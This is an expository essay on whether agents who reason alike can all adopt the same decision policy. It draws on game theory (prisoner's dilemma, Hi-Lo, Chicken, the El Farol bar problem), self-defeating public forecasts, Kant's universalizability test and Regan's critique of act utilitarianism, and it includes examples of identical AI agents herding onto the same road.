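# Can everyone adopt the same decision policy? Self-defeating reasoning and stability among agents who reason alike

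## Policies, games and three tests for universal adoption

People often choose by predicting what others will do. A driver takes the side road because she expects everyone else to stay on the main road, and a diner picks the restaurant he expects to be empty. But the other drivers and diners can reason the same way. This does no harm when everyone gains by doing the same thing. If people all keep right because they expect others to, their expectations are correct. But when people gain by spreading out, a reason for choosing an option stops being a good one if everyone acts on it. The problem belongs to both decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

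Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, put fifty AI agents, each a separate call to the same GPT language model, on two identical roads. If n of the N drivers took a road, the trip on it lasted 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip, while a road with nearly everybody on it took close to 100. Each agent knew the rules and its own recent trips, and had instructions to consider how others might react. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road and 21 on the faster one. All 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, which put 48 drivers on the previously faster road and raised its travel time to almost 97 minutes. From then on, nearly all the agents moved back and forth between the roads together. The same swing can occur without language models. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*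 (2020), cars that respond to slightly outdated travel times all crowd onto one route and later all onto the other.

A forecast did not help. Ezaki and colleagues told every agent which road had been emptier the day before and warned that many drivers would probably switch to it. About 96% of the agents then stayed on the crowded road day after day, and their trips averaged 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, an agent who switched alone would have cut its trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4. The forecast was false because the agents acted on it. Two other model families showed the same tendency but did not settle on one road. Groups of twenty people who got the same warning stayed near an even split, with trips of about 62 minutes. Some of them habitually took the previous day's emptier road, and others avoided it.

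### Acts, policies and equilibrium

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do, possibly at random, for each situation or observation an agent might face. "Take whichever road was emptier yesterday" is a policy, while taking Road B this morning is an act. Game theorists more often speak of a strategy, meaning one player's complete plan for a particular game. If each player moves once and observes nothing beforehand, a strategy is an act or a lottery over acts. Universal adoption means that every agent in the problem follows the same policy and knows that the others do.

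Agents can follow the same policy and still act differently. If drivers with even number plates take Road A and drivers with odd ones take Road B, they all follow the same rule, and the roads fill about evenly. Agents who observe exactly the same things cannot use such a rule, so they can act differently only by chance.

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player by that player's own aims, which need not be selfish. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definitions that game theorists still use. A mixed strategy chooses among acts with fixed probabilities, as when a driver tosses a coin between the roads, and players compare mixed strategies by their expected payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In symbols, a profile s is an equilibrium if every player i satisfies

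pᵢ(s) = max over rᵢ of pᵢ(s; rᵢ),

where pᵢ is the player's payoff and (s; rᵢ) is the same profile with player i's strategy replaced by rᵢ.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. He also proved that every such game has a symmetric equilibrium, in which players in interchangeable positions use the same strategy. The road game shows why the second result matters for agents who reason alike. Twenty-five drivers on each road is an equilibrium, but fifty identical agents with identical information cannot simply decide on it, because half of them would have to decide differently from the rest. They can each toss a fair coin, which is also an equilibrium, and chance imbalances raise the average trip only from 60 minutes to 60.8.

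Equilibrium reasoning usually assumes common knowledge, which requires more than everyone knowing the same thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Once somebody announces it aloud, each student knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, also assumed that agents know they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information", so each knows that the others can infer whatever she can from a public fact.

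That addition matters because, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, common knowledge of the game and of everyone's rationality does not guarantee that players reach an equilibrium, even when there is only one. Each player must also be able to replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its conclusion.

### Four games

Four two-player games show most of the ways a shared policy can succeed or fail. Each table lists the row player's payoff first.

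The prisoner's dilemma goes back to experiments that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff of 3 and the cooperator, the "sucker", gets 0. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two defectors get 1 each.

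| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

Hi-Lo is a matching game in which one match is better than the other. For example, two friends want to meet at one of two parties, High or Low. The High party is better, but neither friend knows which party the other will go to.

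| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matches are equilibria. Hi-Lo is also a common-interest game, meaning that both players get the same payoff as each other in any given outcome, so neither friend has any motive to outwit the other.

In an anti-coordination game, the players gain by choosing different acts. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes an example in which two robots start midway between two charging bays and must move at the same moment. The task succeeds only if they go to different bays.

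| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Right | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is also a common-interest game, so failures in it don't come from conflict. If we swap the names "Left" and "Right" for one robot only, the table becomes that of a game in which both win by matching. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) includes this equivalence, which holds as long as behavior does not depend on labels. When two agents run the same reasoning over the same labels, their behavior does depend on the labels, and the two games have very different outcomes.

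Chicken adds conflict to anti-coordination. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each would like the other to be the one who yields.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Dare | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither player randomizes, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player dares and the other yields. The players prefer different equilibria.

### Three tests

Suppose that everyone adopts a policy. One can then ask three questions about it.

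- Consistency: does the prediction that justifies the policy stay true when everyone follows it?
- Stability: does each agent still do best by following the policy when all the others follow it?
- Collective success: do agents who all follow the policy do at least as well, by their own aims, as they would under any other shared policy?

Stability is Nash's condition applied to a profile in which everyone uses the same strategy. Consistency applies to a policy together with the reason for it, so the same policy can pass or fail depending on why an agent holds it. The test of collective success compares only shared policies. In the table below, the players have no signal that distinguishes them, and they randomize independently if they randomize at all. A policy is stable if its payoff in the third column is at least as high as the payoff in the fourth, and collectively successful if its third-column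 payoff equals the payoff in the fifth.

| Policy | Prediction behind it | Payoff if both follow it | Payoff from the other act, alone | Best payoff under a shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: always defect | The other defects (true) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate | The other cooperates (true) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Hi-Lo: always Low | The other goes to Low (true) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
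| Anti-coordination: always Left | The other goes right (false) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Anti-coordination: toss a coin | The other is equally likely to go either way (true) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Chicken: always yield | The other yields (true) | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Chicken: always dare | The other yields (false) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chicken: toss a coin | The other is equally likely to yield or dare (true) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For the coin tosses, the fourth column gives the payoff from switching to either act for certain. The last column takes a little algebra. If both robots go left with probability p, they end up at different bays with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. If both drivers in Chicken yield with probability y, each expects 5y − 2y², which keeps rising until y reaches 1. In the prisoner's dilemma two players who cooperate with probability c expect 1 + c each, so constant cooperation is best.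 (That is not true of every prisoner's dilemma. If the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs were above 2, a shared policy of sometimes defecting would beat it.)

"Always defect" passes consistency and stability but fails collective success. It needs no prediction, because defecting yields more whatever the other player does. If a player defects because she expects to get 3 from a cooperator, her prediction fails when the other player reasons the same way, but she still has no reason to change her act. "Always cooperate" passes consistency and collective success but fails stability, because each player could get 3 by defecting alone.

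Always choosing Low in Hi-Lo is harder to dismiss than it first seems. It is worse for both friends than always choosing High, but neither can do better by switching alone, and Low is the right choice for anyone more than 60% confident that the other will be there. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains why we can't rule out Low by saying that a friend with no evidence should put the odds at fifty-fifty, which would make High the better bet. If fifty-fifty is the reasonable estimate, the other friend will make it too and go to High for certain, so the estimate was wrong. Always choosing High survives universal adoption, but this argument for it fails the consistency test.

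A fixed choice in the anti-coordination game fails all three tests. A robot that goes left because it expects the other to go right will collide with an identical robot that had the same expectation. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that copies of one language model tended to make the same choice as each other when they had nothing to break the tie. The economist Brian Arthur gave the best-known version with many players. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), a hundred people each decide whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only with fewer than sixty inside, and "If all believe few will go, all will go." Tossing a coin passes all three tests, but the robots still collide half the time, because the collective success test requires only that no other shared policy does better.

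In Chicken, no policy passes all three tests. Constant yielding is the best shared policy, but each driver has a reason to abandon it. Tossing a fair coin is the only stable shared policy, and it earns each driver an average of 2, compared with 3 from constant yielding. No policy passes all three tests in the prisoner's dilemma either, because the only stable policy is the collectively worse one. In Hi-Lo and the robots' game, where the players' payoffs always coincide, some policy passes all three.

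Every stable policy has at least one justification that passes the consistency test, which is the prediction that the others will follow the policy too. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, finds this idea in Nash's doctoral thesis. Players who know the structure of a game can use its solution to predict one another, and each is then content to play the predicted part. However, a policy can pass the consistency test without being stable. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma predict each other perfectly, but each could still gain by defecting.

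### Playing against an exact copy

The stability test has one player change her act while the others keep theirs. It is odd to suppose this of some agents. *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and plays a prisoner's dilemma against a distant, perfect copy of itself. If the two receive the same inputs, they will both cooperate or both defect.

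Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent cannot influence whether its copy cooperates. If the copy cooperates with probability p, then with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2p, so an agent who follows CDT defects.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on its being chosen. An agent who follows EDT cooperates here, because it can be sure that its copy will choose the same act, and mutual cooperation is worth 2 to it while mutual defection is worth 1.

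The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference as one between efficacy and auspiciousness: cooperating is a good sign that the copy will cooperate, but does not cause it to. Two copies who follow CDT get 1 each, and two who follow EDT get 2 each. Defenders of CDT accept those payoffs but reply that, given what the other copy did, each defector would have got 0 by cooperating.

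## Predictions and plans that fail when everyone relies on them

We can write the consistency test as an equation. Let P be a forecast that everyone hears and believes, such as the share of drivers who will take a certain road. People choose with P in mind, and their choices together produce an outcome, R(P). The forecast is correct only if

R(P) = P.

Mathematicians call a value of P that satisfies this equation a fixed point of R. A forecast that is not a fixed point will be wrong once people have reacted to it, however good the information behind it.

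### Holmes, Moriarty and a theory that both players know

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). He illustrated this with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover, from where he can escape to the Continent, when he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform. Moriarty can hire a faster train. Holmes's train stops only at Canterbury on the way, and Moriarty will kill him if they get off at the same station. If both expect Holmes to go to Dover, Moriarty will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But if both expect that, Moriarty will stop at Canterbury and Holmes should stay on the train. Each further step reverses the conclusion, so no definite forecast of Holmes's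 choice is a fixed point.

Morgenstern returned to the story in 1944 with the mathematician John von Neumann. They gave Moriarty a payoff of 100 for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes reached the Continent, and 0 if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on to Dover. Holmes's payoffs were the negatives of Moriarty's. In the equilibrium, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 60% and Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 60%. Neither man can profit from knowing the other's probabilities. They end up at the same station 48% of the time, so Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London, in a line quoted by Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*.

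Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where this appears, also argues for demanding this kind of solution. Suppose there were a completely convincing theory of how to play. Both players could learn it, so each would have to assume that the other had worked out his strategy. The theory could therefore recommend only strategies that remain good when the opponent knows them.

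Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, gives a more general version. Suppose one can prove, from premises that both players know, that player A must choose one particular strategy and player B another. Each player can follow the proof, predict the other's strategy and, being rational, choose a best reply to it. So if rationality singles out one strategy for each player, those strategies must form a Nash equilibrium. But even if a game has only one equilibrium, it follows that rational players must play it only if one also assumes that rationality settles what they should do, which Sugden doubts.

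### When a published forecast can come true

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate paper, showed that a public forecast can sometimes be correct even though people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, by their result, a correct forecast exists if R, the function that gives the outcome for each forecast, is continuous and bounded. Continuity means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

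Simon wrote about election polls, and the proof is short when the forecast is one candidate's share of the vote. The share cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so R(P) − P is zero or more when the forecast is 0 and zero or less when the forecast is 100. If R has no jumps, the difference must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, covers several quantities at once. Suppose a candidate would get 59% of the vote without a forecast, but loses half a point for every point by which a published forecast puts her above 50%, because some supporters stay at home. If the forecast were 59%, she would get only 54.5%. A forecast of 56% would be correct, because it would lower her share by three points, to 56%.

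The theorem doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can find the right number by trial and error. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), corrected the philosopher Roger Buck for reading it that way. If the candidate instead lost two points for every point the forecast was above 50%, and gained two for every point it was below, a forecast of 53% would come true. But a forecaster who started at 59% and published each result as the next forecast would see results of 41%, 77% and then 5%. To find 53%, the forecaster has to know R in advance. As Palacio-Vera points out, that includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so there may be a correct forecast that no one can discover.

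Some forecasts come true because people believe them. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a hermit, R slopes downwards and can have at most one fixed point, but if everyone is a tracker, it slopes upwards and can have several. Depositors who expect a run withdraw their money and cause one, while depositors who expect calm leave their money in the bank and no run happens, so both expectations pass the consistency test. Joining the run is even a stable policy, since nobody wants to be last in the queue, though the depositors would all be better off if they stayed calm.

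The continuity condition has drawn more criticism. In a letter to a newspaper, *In short*, Barrow (1998) objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem: A refutation* argues that Simon's proof depends less on mathematics than on assumptions about society. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

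Barrow is right about Holmes, who must choose between two stations with nothing in between. But the vote share in a large electorate is nearly continuous if voters change their minds at different points, and jumps only if many of them change at the same point, however large the electorate. Similarity between agents can therefore remove a fixed point that a more varied group would have.

### A hundred people and one bar

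This happens in Arthur's bar problem, where each of the hundred people goes only if she expects fewer than 60 to attend. If they share a forecast below 60, everyone goes, and the forecast is too low by more than 40. If they share a forecast of 60 or more, nobody goes, and the forecast is too high by at least 60. If their thresholds instead ran from 1 to 100, with a different one for each person, a shared forecast of 50 would be correct, because exactly fifty people would go.

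One way around the jump is to randomize the forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn to make randomized forecasts that are calibrated, meaning that outcomes match them on average, even if people's reactions are discontinuous. At the bar, the forecaster could announce slightly under 60 in a randomly chosen 60% of weeks and slightly over 60 in the rest. Forecasts and attendance would then both average about 60. But the bar would be either full or empty every week, and anyone who treated the two announcements as the same number could not tell which to expect. Perdomo shows more generally that a forecast can be calibrated in this sense and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

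The other way is for the people to randomize. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, give explicit payoffs: U for an evening at an uncrowded bar, −C for an evening at a crowded one, and 0 for staying at home. Suppose that everyone goes with probability p. Someone who randomizes in equilibrium must find going and staying at home equally good. With Arthur's threshold, this requires

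U × Pr(at most 58 of the other 99 go) = C × Pr(at least 59 of the other 99 go).

As p rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so exactly one value of p satisfies the equation. That value is about 0.59 if a crowded evening is as bad as an uncrowded one is good, and about 0.56 if it is three times as bad. The forecast that each person will attend with that probability is a fixed point, because nobody who believes it has a reason to behave differently.

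The mixture passes the consistency and stability tests but does badly on collective success. Going must be worth the same as staying home, so everyone's expected payoff is 0, no better than if there were no bar. The table shows the results for other shared probabilities when U and C are both 1.

| Everyone goes with probability | Average payoff per person | Payoff from always going, alone | Payoff from never going, alone |
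|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If everyone goes to the bar with the same probability, the best probability is about 0.49, which keeps the bar uncrowded on nearly 98% of evenings. This policy isn't stable, because anyone who knows the bar will almost certainly be pleasant would do better to go every time.

Arthur did not expect people to calculate any of this. In his computer experiments, each of the hundred agents got a random handful of simple rules for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60. About 40% of the rules in use predicted attendance above 60 and about 60% predicted attendance below it, though individual agents kept changing rules. Arthur explains the balance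 by supposing that 70% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 for a while. Only about 30 people would then go, so rules that predicted about 30 would do better, and agents who switched to them would start going.

He left readers to consider what would happen if all the agents had the same set of rules. They would also have the same attendance record, so they would all rate the same rule most accurate and act on its forecast. Attendance would be 0 or 100 every week. If the shared rule were "the same as last week", the bar would alternate between full and empty.

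Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem* that Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the minority game in 1997. In this game, which researchers now also give to language models, an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two options, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few strategies, each a table listing a choice for every possible sequence of recent results. She tracks how well each strategy would have done, whether or not she used it, and plays the one with the highest score. Polenakis and colleagues explain that if all the players predicted in the same way, they would fall into repeating cycles or fail to use the available capacity. With 101 players, as many as 50 can win a round. If they all follow the same deterministic rule, they all choose the same option and nobody wins. If each player tosses a coin instead, about 46 win on average,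 so even this crude variety avoids most of the loss.

### Playing tennis while others are at church

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for maxims, the principles on which people act. In Sugden's summary, a choice is rational if it follows from a principle that the chooser can will to be a universal law for all rational agents. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get his loan.

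Kant scholars have long noticed that harmless plans can fail in the same way. Suppose someone plays tennis on Sunday mornings because her neighbors are at church and the courts are free. If all the neighbors adopted her plan, the courts would be full. Her maxim, like the false promise, works only because others do not follow it, but it is hard to see what she has done wrong. She deceives nobody and takes nothing anyone else wanted at that hour.

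The tennis player could reply that her maxim is really to play when the courts are free, which everyone can adopt. If many people came one morning, most would find the courts occupied and go home. A policy that responds to what an agent observes can survive universal adoption when a fixed plan cannot. But the borrower could likewise say that his maxim is to make false promises only while people generally believe promises. If everyone adopted it, trust would collapse, the condition would no longer hold, and nobody following the maxim would lie. So the rewording does not explain why the tennis player is innocent and the borrower is not. The more plausible explanation is that the borrower deceives the lender, which would be wrong even if no one else did it.

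A plan that would fail if everyone adopted it has a practical weakness only if other people are likely to reason the same way. The tennis player's prediction is true because her neighbors prefer to be at church. If they were also looking for a free court, and each had worked out that Sunday morning was the quietest time, her plan would fail for the same reason that a shared forecast fails at Arthur's bar.

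### What reason is there to use the right probabilities?

The would-be tennis players could choose their mornings at random, as the bar-goers choose their evenings. But in a mixed equilibrium, nobody has a positive reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. If everyone else goes to the bar with probability 0.59, then going, staying at home, and any mixture of the two are all worth 0, so a person loses nothing by going every week. If everybody reasons like this and goes, they all get −1.

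Sugden shows that the problem is general. By the rules of expected utility, a lottery between two acts can never be better than both of them. His example is a version of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, A wins if the choices match, and B wins if they differ. Given the payoffs, each player chooses heads with probability one third in the only equilibrium. That mixture is rational for A only if he believes that B will choose heads with probability exactly one third. But every other choice is then equally rational, so no belief can make the mixture A's only rational choice.

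John Harsanyi suggested in 1973 that each player's real payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player knows. If some people like the bar a little more than others, the 59% who like it most can have a definite reason to go, and the rest a definite reason to stay home. To an outsider, they seem to be randomizing. Sugden replies that this avoids the difficulty by denying that the stated payoffs are the true ones. Harsanyi's suggestion also doesn't help exact copies, because their tastes are the same.

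Douglas Hofstadter recommends that an agent think of herself as choosing for everyone who reasons as she does. Such an agent does have a reason to prefer one probability to another, but at the bar she has reason to prefer 0.49 to the equilibrium probability.

Robert Aumann proposed in 1987 that a mixture describes what the other players believe. On this reading, "A chooses heads with probability one third" means that B is one-third confident that A will choose heads, whether or not A randomizes. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave conditions under which such beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game, it is enough that each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other believes about her choice. With more players, their result also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior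 probabilities and that the players' beliefs about one another's choices are common knowledge.

This removes the need for a reason to randomize, but it does not make the agents spread out. Consider again the two identical robots that must go to different charging bays. If each is 50% confident that the other will go left, their beliefs form an equilibrium and each is indifferent between the bays. But if both break the tie with the same deterministic rule, they will go to the same bay every time. Their beliefs are a poor guide to what they will do because they treat the two choices as independent.

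Sugden also questions how the players could have arrived at such beliefs. Aumann's 1987 argument assumes that each player will receive private information that leads him to choose one act or the other, and that both start with the same probabilities for what that information will be. In Matching Pennies, A is indifferent, so the information can't be a reason to prefer heads. Sugden concludes that it must be something like a psychological impulse. The players would then have deduced, without using any psychology, that the impulse to choose heads has a probability of exactly one third. Sugden calls this "an astounding result" and takes it as a reason to doubt the assumptions. Aumann holds that rational people with the same information have no basis for different probabilities, but Sugden thinks the information may not determine a single rational belief.

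Without the shared starting point, common knowledge of rationality rules out very little. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce showed in 1984 that it allows any strategy that an endless chain of beliefs can support. In Matching Pennies, A can choose heads because he thinks B will choose heads, which B might do because she thinks A will choose tails, which A might do because he thinks B will choose tails, and so on. This chain is consistent, but so is one that supports tails, and A has no reason to believe one rather than the other. Sugden concludes that in games like this, common knowledge of rationality is "an incoherent assumption", because it requires each player to have definite probabilities for what the other will do but may leave them no way to form any.

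He contrasts this with predicting rain in Norwich ten days ahead. Meteorologists may disagree, but each can explain her estimate by pointing to climate records, current conditions and a theory of the weather. Players who know only the payoffs and each other's rationality have no comparable basis for an estimate. Arthur's agents have a better one, because they can look up how many people came in previous weeks.

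## Act utilitarians who each wait on what the others will do

Players may have no sound basis for predicting each other even when they want exactly the same thing. Philosophers have studied this problem most closely with act utilitarians, who hold that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act open to the agent. Act utilitarians who agree about which outcomes are good play only common-interest games with one another, so none of them has a motive to cheat. But the consequences of an act often depend on what other people do. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* points out that in such cases a person can't usefully apply the principle of utility until she has some idea of how the others will act.

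The difficulty arises for utilitarianism as a guide to individual conduct, which was not always its main purpose. According to Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, the early utilitarians cared more about social and political reform, and a tradition running from Henry Sidgwick to today's effective altruism movement reversed the emphasis.

David Hodgson raised the problem in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, credits Hodgson with first noticing what is puzzling about Hi-Lo, and retells the game with two footballers. One must pass the ball at the same moment as the other runs to meet it. If both go right, they have an 11% chance of a goal, and if both go left, 10%. If they go different ways, they have no chance. Their coach tells them both to go right. One player objects that going right is a good move for him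 only if his teammate goes right too, and that the coach has given his teammate no better reason to do so than the coach has given him.

The coach answered the question "What should we do?", the starting point for later theories of team reasoning. The player is asking what he should do, given what he expects his teammate to do. Act utilitarianism addresses only the player's question. Under rule utilitarianism, each person should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it, so both players should go right.

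### Promises between people who keep them only when it helps

Hodgson's best-known argument concerns a society of rational act utilitarians who all know this about each other. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* summarizes it, the argument starts from the idea that promises and truth-telling are valuable because they let people make plans and share information, but only if people expect promises to be kept and statements to be true.

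Suppose Ann and Bob are act utilitarians, and Ann promises to meet Bob at noon. She will go only if going has the best consequences, and her promise affects the consequences only if Bob expects her. Bob knows this, so he has a reason to expect her only if he thinks that she thinks he expects her. However long they reason this way, neither finds a reason that doesn't depend on the other already having one. Truth-telling has the same problem, because a true statement helps only a hearer who believes it. Hodgson concluded that people like Ann and Bob would lose the benefits of both promising and truth-telling. According to the MIT handout, even if he was right, it would not obviously follow that act utilitarianism is false. It might be a true theory that people should not always live by.

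Two arrangements pass the consistency and stability tests. In one, everyone ignores what others say, so a speaker gains nothing by choosing true sentences over false ones, and hearers are right to ignore her. In the other, everyone trusts what others say, so a speaker who wants to inform people has a reason to tell the truth, and hearers are right to trust her. Hodgson needed to show that act utilitarianism rules out the second arrangement, but his argument shows only that act utilitarianism does not by itself favor that arrangement.

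David Lewis made a related reply in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly assumes that his utilitarians can reason only from the premises he used to describe them, namely that they are rational, know a great deal and are act utilitarians. Those premises leave open whether the agents also know, for instance, that people around them have usually told the truth. If they do know this, they have a reason to believe what they hear, and speakers have a reason to be truthful. So Hodgson and Lewis disagree about whether the agents may know anything about one another beyond what the example stipulates. Lewis defended utilitarianism against Hodgson's argument even though he rejected the theory, as Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*.

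In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper argues that this reply is too quick. She objects that Lewis and Allan Gibbard, who also answered Hodgson, discuss particular cases of truth-telling without first settling whether a general practice of it is possible among act utilitarians. Assuming the practice, she argues, would beg the question. Her objection is strong if the puzzle is how communication could begin among act utilitarians, but weaker if people who already talk and make promises become act utilitarians, because they start with evidence about how others respond to words.

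Two of Hodgson's critics tried to show that the practice could begin from almost nothing. Peter Singer argued that a hearer with no reason to believe a statement has no reason to disbelieve it either, and will find it slightly easier to take it as true. Once both sides know about this small bias, it gives the speaker a reason to be truthful, which gives the hearer more reason to believe, and so on. J. L. Mackie imagined calling out "Go to your left!" to someone he was about to collide with on the pavement. He thought the other person would obey, since both want to avoid a collision.

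Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, replies to Singer that the easiest thing of all is to ignore the statement. He replies to Mackie that in a world without established speech, a passer-by would have more reason to think Mackie was exercising his voice. Regan agrees that the critics refute Hodgson, because act utilitarians can use agreements. But he denies that they are guaranteed to be able to use them, because whether an agreement affects what they do depends on facts about them other than their being act utilitarians.

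### Whiff and Poof

Regan's main example involves no promises. Whiff and Poof, the only two agents in the moral universe, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The table gives the overall value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If both agents push, each acts rightly, because not pushing would have lowered the value from 10 to 0. If neither pushes, each also acts rightly, because pushing alone would have lowered it from 6 to 0. So two agents can follow act utilitarianism perfectly and produce 6 when they could have produced 10. Gibbard made the same point before Regan. The result does not depend on ignorance or bad judgment, because Regan uses an objective version of act utilitarianism, in which the rightness of an act depends on the facts, not the agent's beliefs.

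Whenever a group produces the best outcome it can, every member is doing what act utilitarianism requires. If one member could have improved the outcome by acting differently, the group could have improved it too, and the outcome would not have been the best. Regan complains that hardly anyone had separated whether the best outcome requires everyone to follow act utilitarianism from whether everyone following it guarantees the best outcome. Critics wrongly thought they had shown that following act utilitarianism sometimes prevents the best outcome, and defenders wrongly thought they had shown that following it guarantees the best outcome.

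It seems obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. Regan agrees, but he denies that act utilitarianism makes it obvious. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3, so he pushes. Poof reasons the same way. But this result depends on the values of the outcomes. Suppose the outcome is worth 5 instead of 0 when only Whiff pushes, and each still thinks the other is equally likely to push or not. For Whiff, the expected value is 7.5 if he pushes and 3 if he doesn't, so he pushes. For Poof, it is 5 if he pushes and 5.5 if he doesn't, so he doesn't push. The result is worth 5, which is worse than if both had pushed (10) or neither had (6).

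An appeal to symmetry does no better. On this argument, whatever the theory requires of Whiff it must also require of Poof, so both should take whichever action is best if both take it. In Regan's counterexample, the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The argument implies that both should push, but then either could raise the value to 4 by holding back. J. J. C. Smart suggested that in such cases each agent should use the random strategy that would be best if all used it. Here each would push with probability 0.8, for an average of 3.2, which is still less than the 4 they would get if exactly one pushed.

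In a more tempting argument, Whiff reasons from Poof's theory: "If I push, the right act for Poof is to push, and he does what is right. If I don't push, he won't either. So I am choosing between 10 and 6." Regan answers that this confuses the assumption that Poof does the right act with the assumption that he would do the right act whatever Whiff did. Only the second supports the argument. If it holds for both men, each one's choice determines the other's, though they choose separately and without communicating, which Regan found paradoxical. Exact copies come close to this, because their choices match without either causing the other. But Regan treats the behavior of anyone the agent cannot influence as a fixed part of her circumstances, as causal decision theory does.

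Letting the two men talk would not be enough either. Suppose they agree to push. If Poof keeps the agreement, Whiff should keep it, and if Poof breaks it, Whiff should break it, so both men satisfy act utilitarianism whether they both keep the agreement or both break it. Where most people keep their agreements, it may be true that Whiff should keep his word whatever Poof does, to strengthen the general practice. But where most people ignore their agreements, keeping one more would achieve almost nothing.

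Some act utilitarians hope that one person's example will lead others to act. Regan considers a dictatorship with a thousand subjects, in which a rising by at least 500 would succeed and a smaller one would end in executions. If nobody rebels, each person is acting rightly, because a lone rebel would die for nothing. Jan Narveson proposed that somebody should start the rising by running through the streets with a gun. Regan shows that this proposal depends on many assumptions, including that the others want to act rightly, know that everyone else wants to, know what a rising would achieve, know that the others know this, and so on. Even if all these assumptions hold, nothing guarantees that 499 people will follow one person's example.

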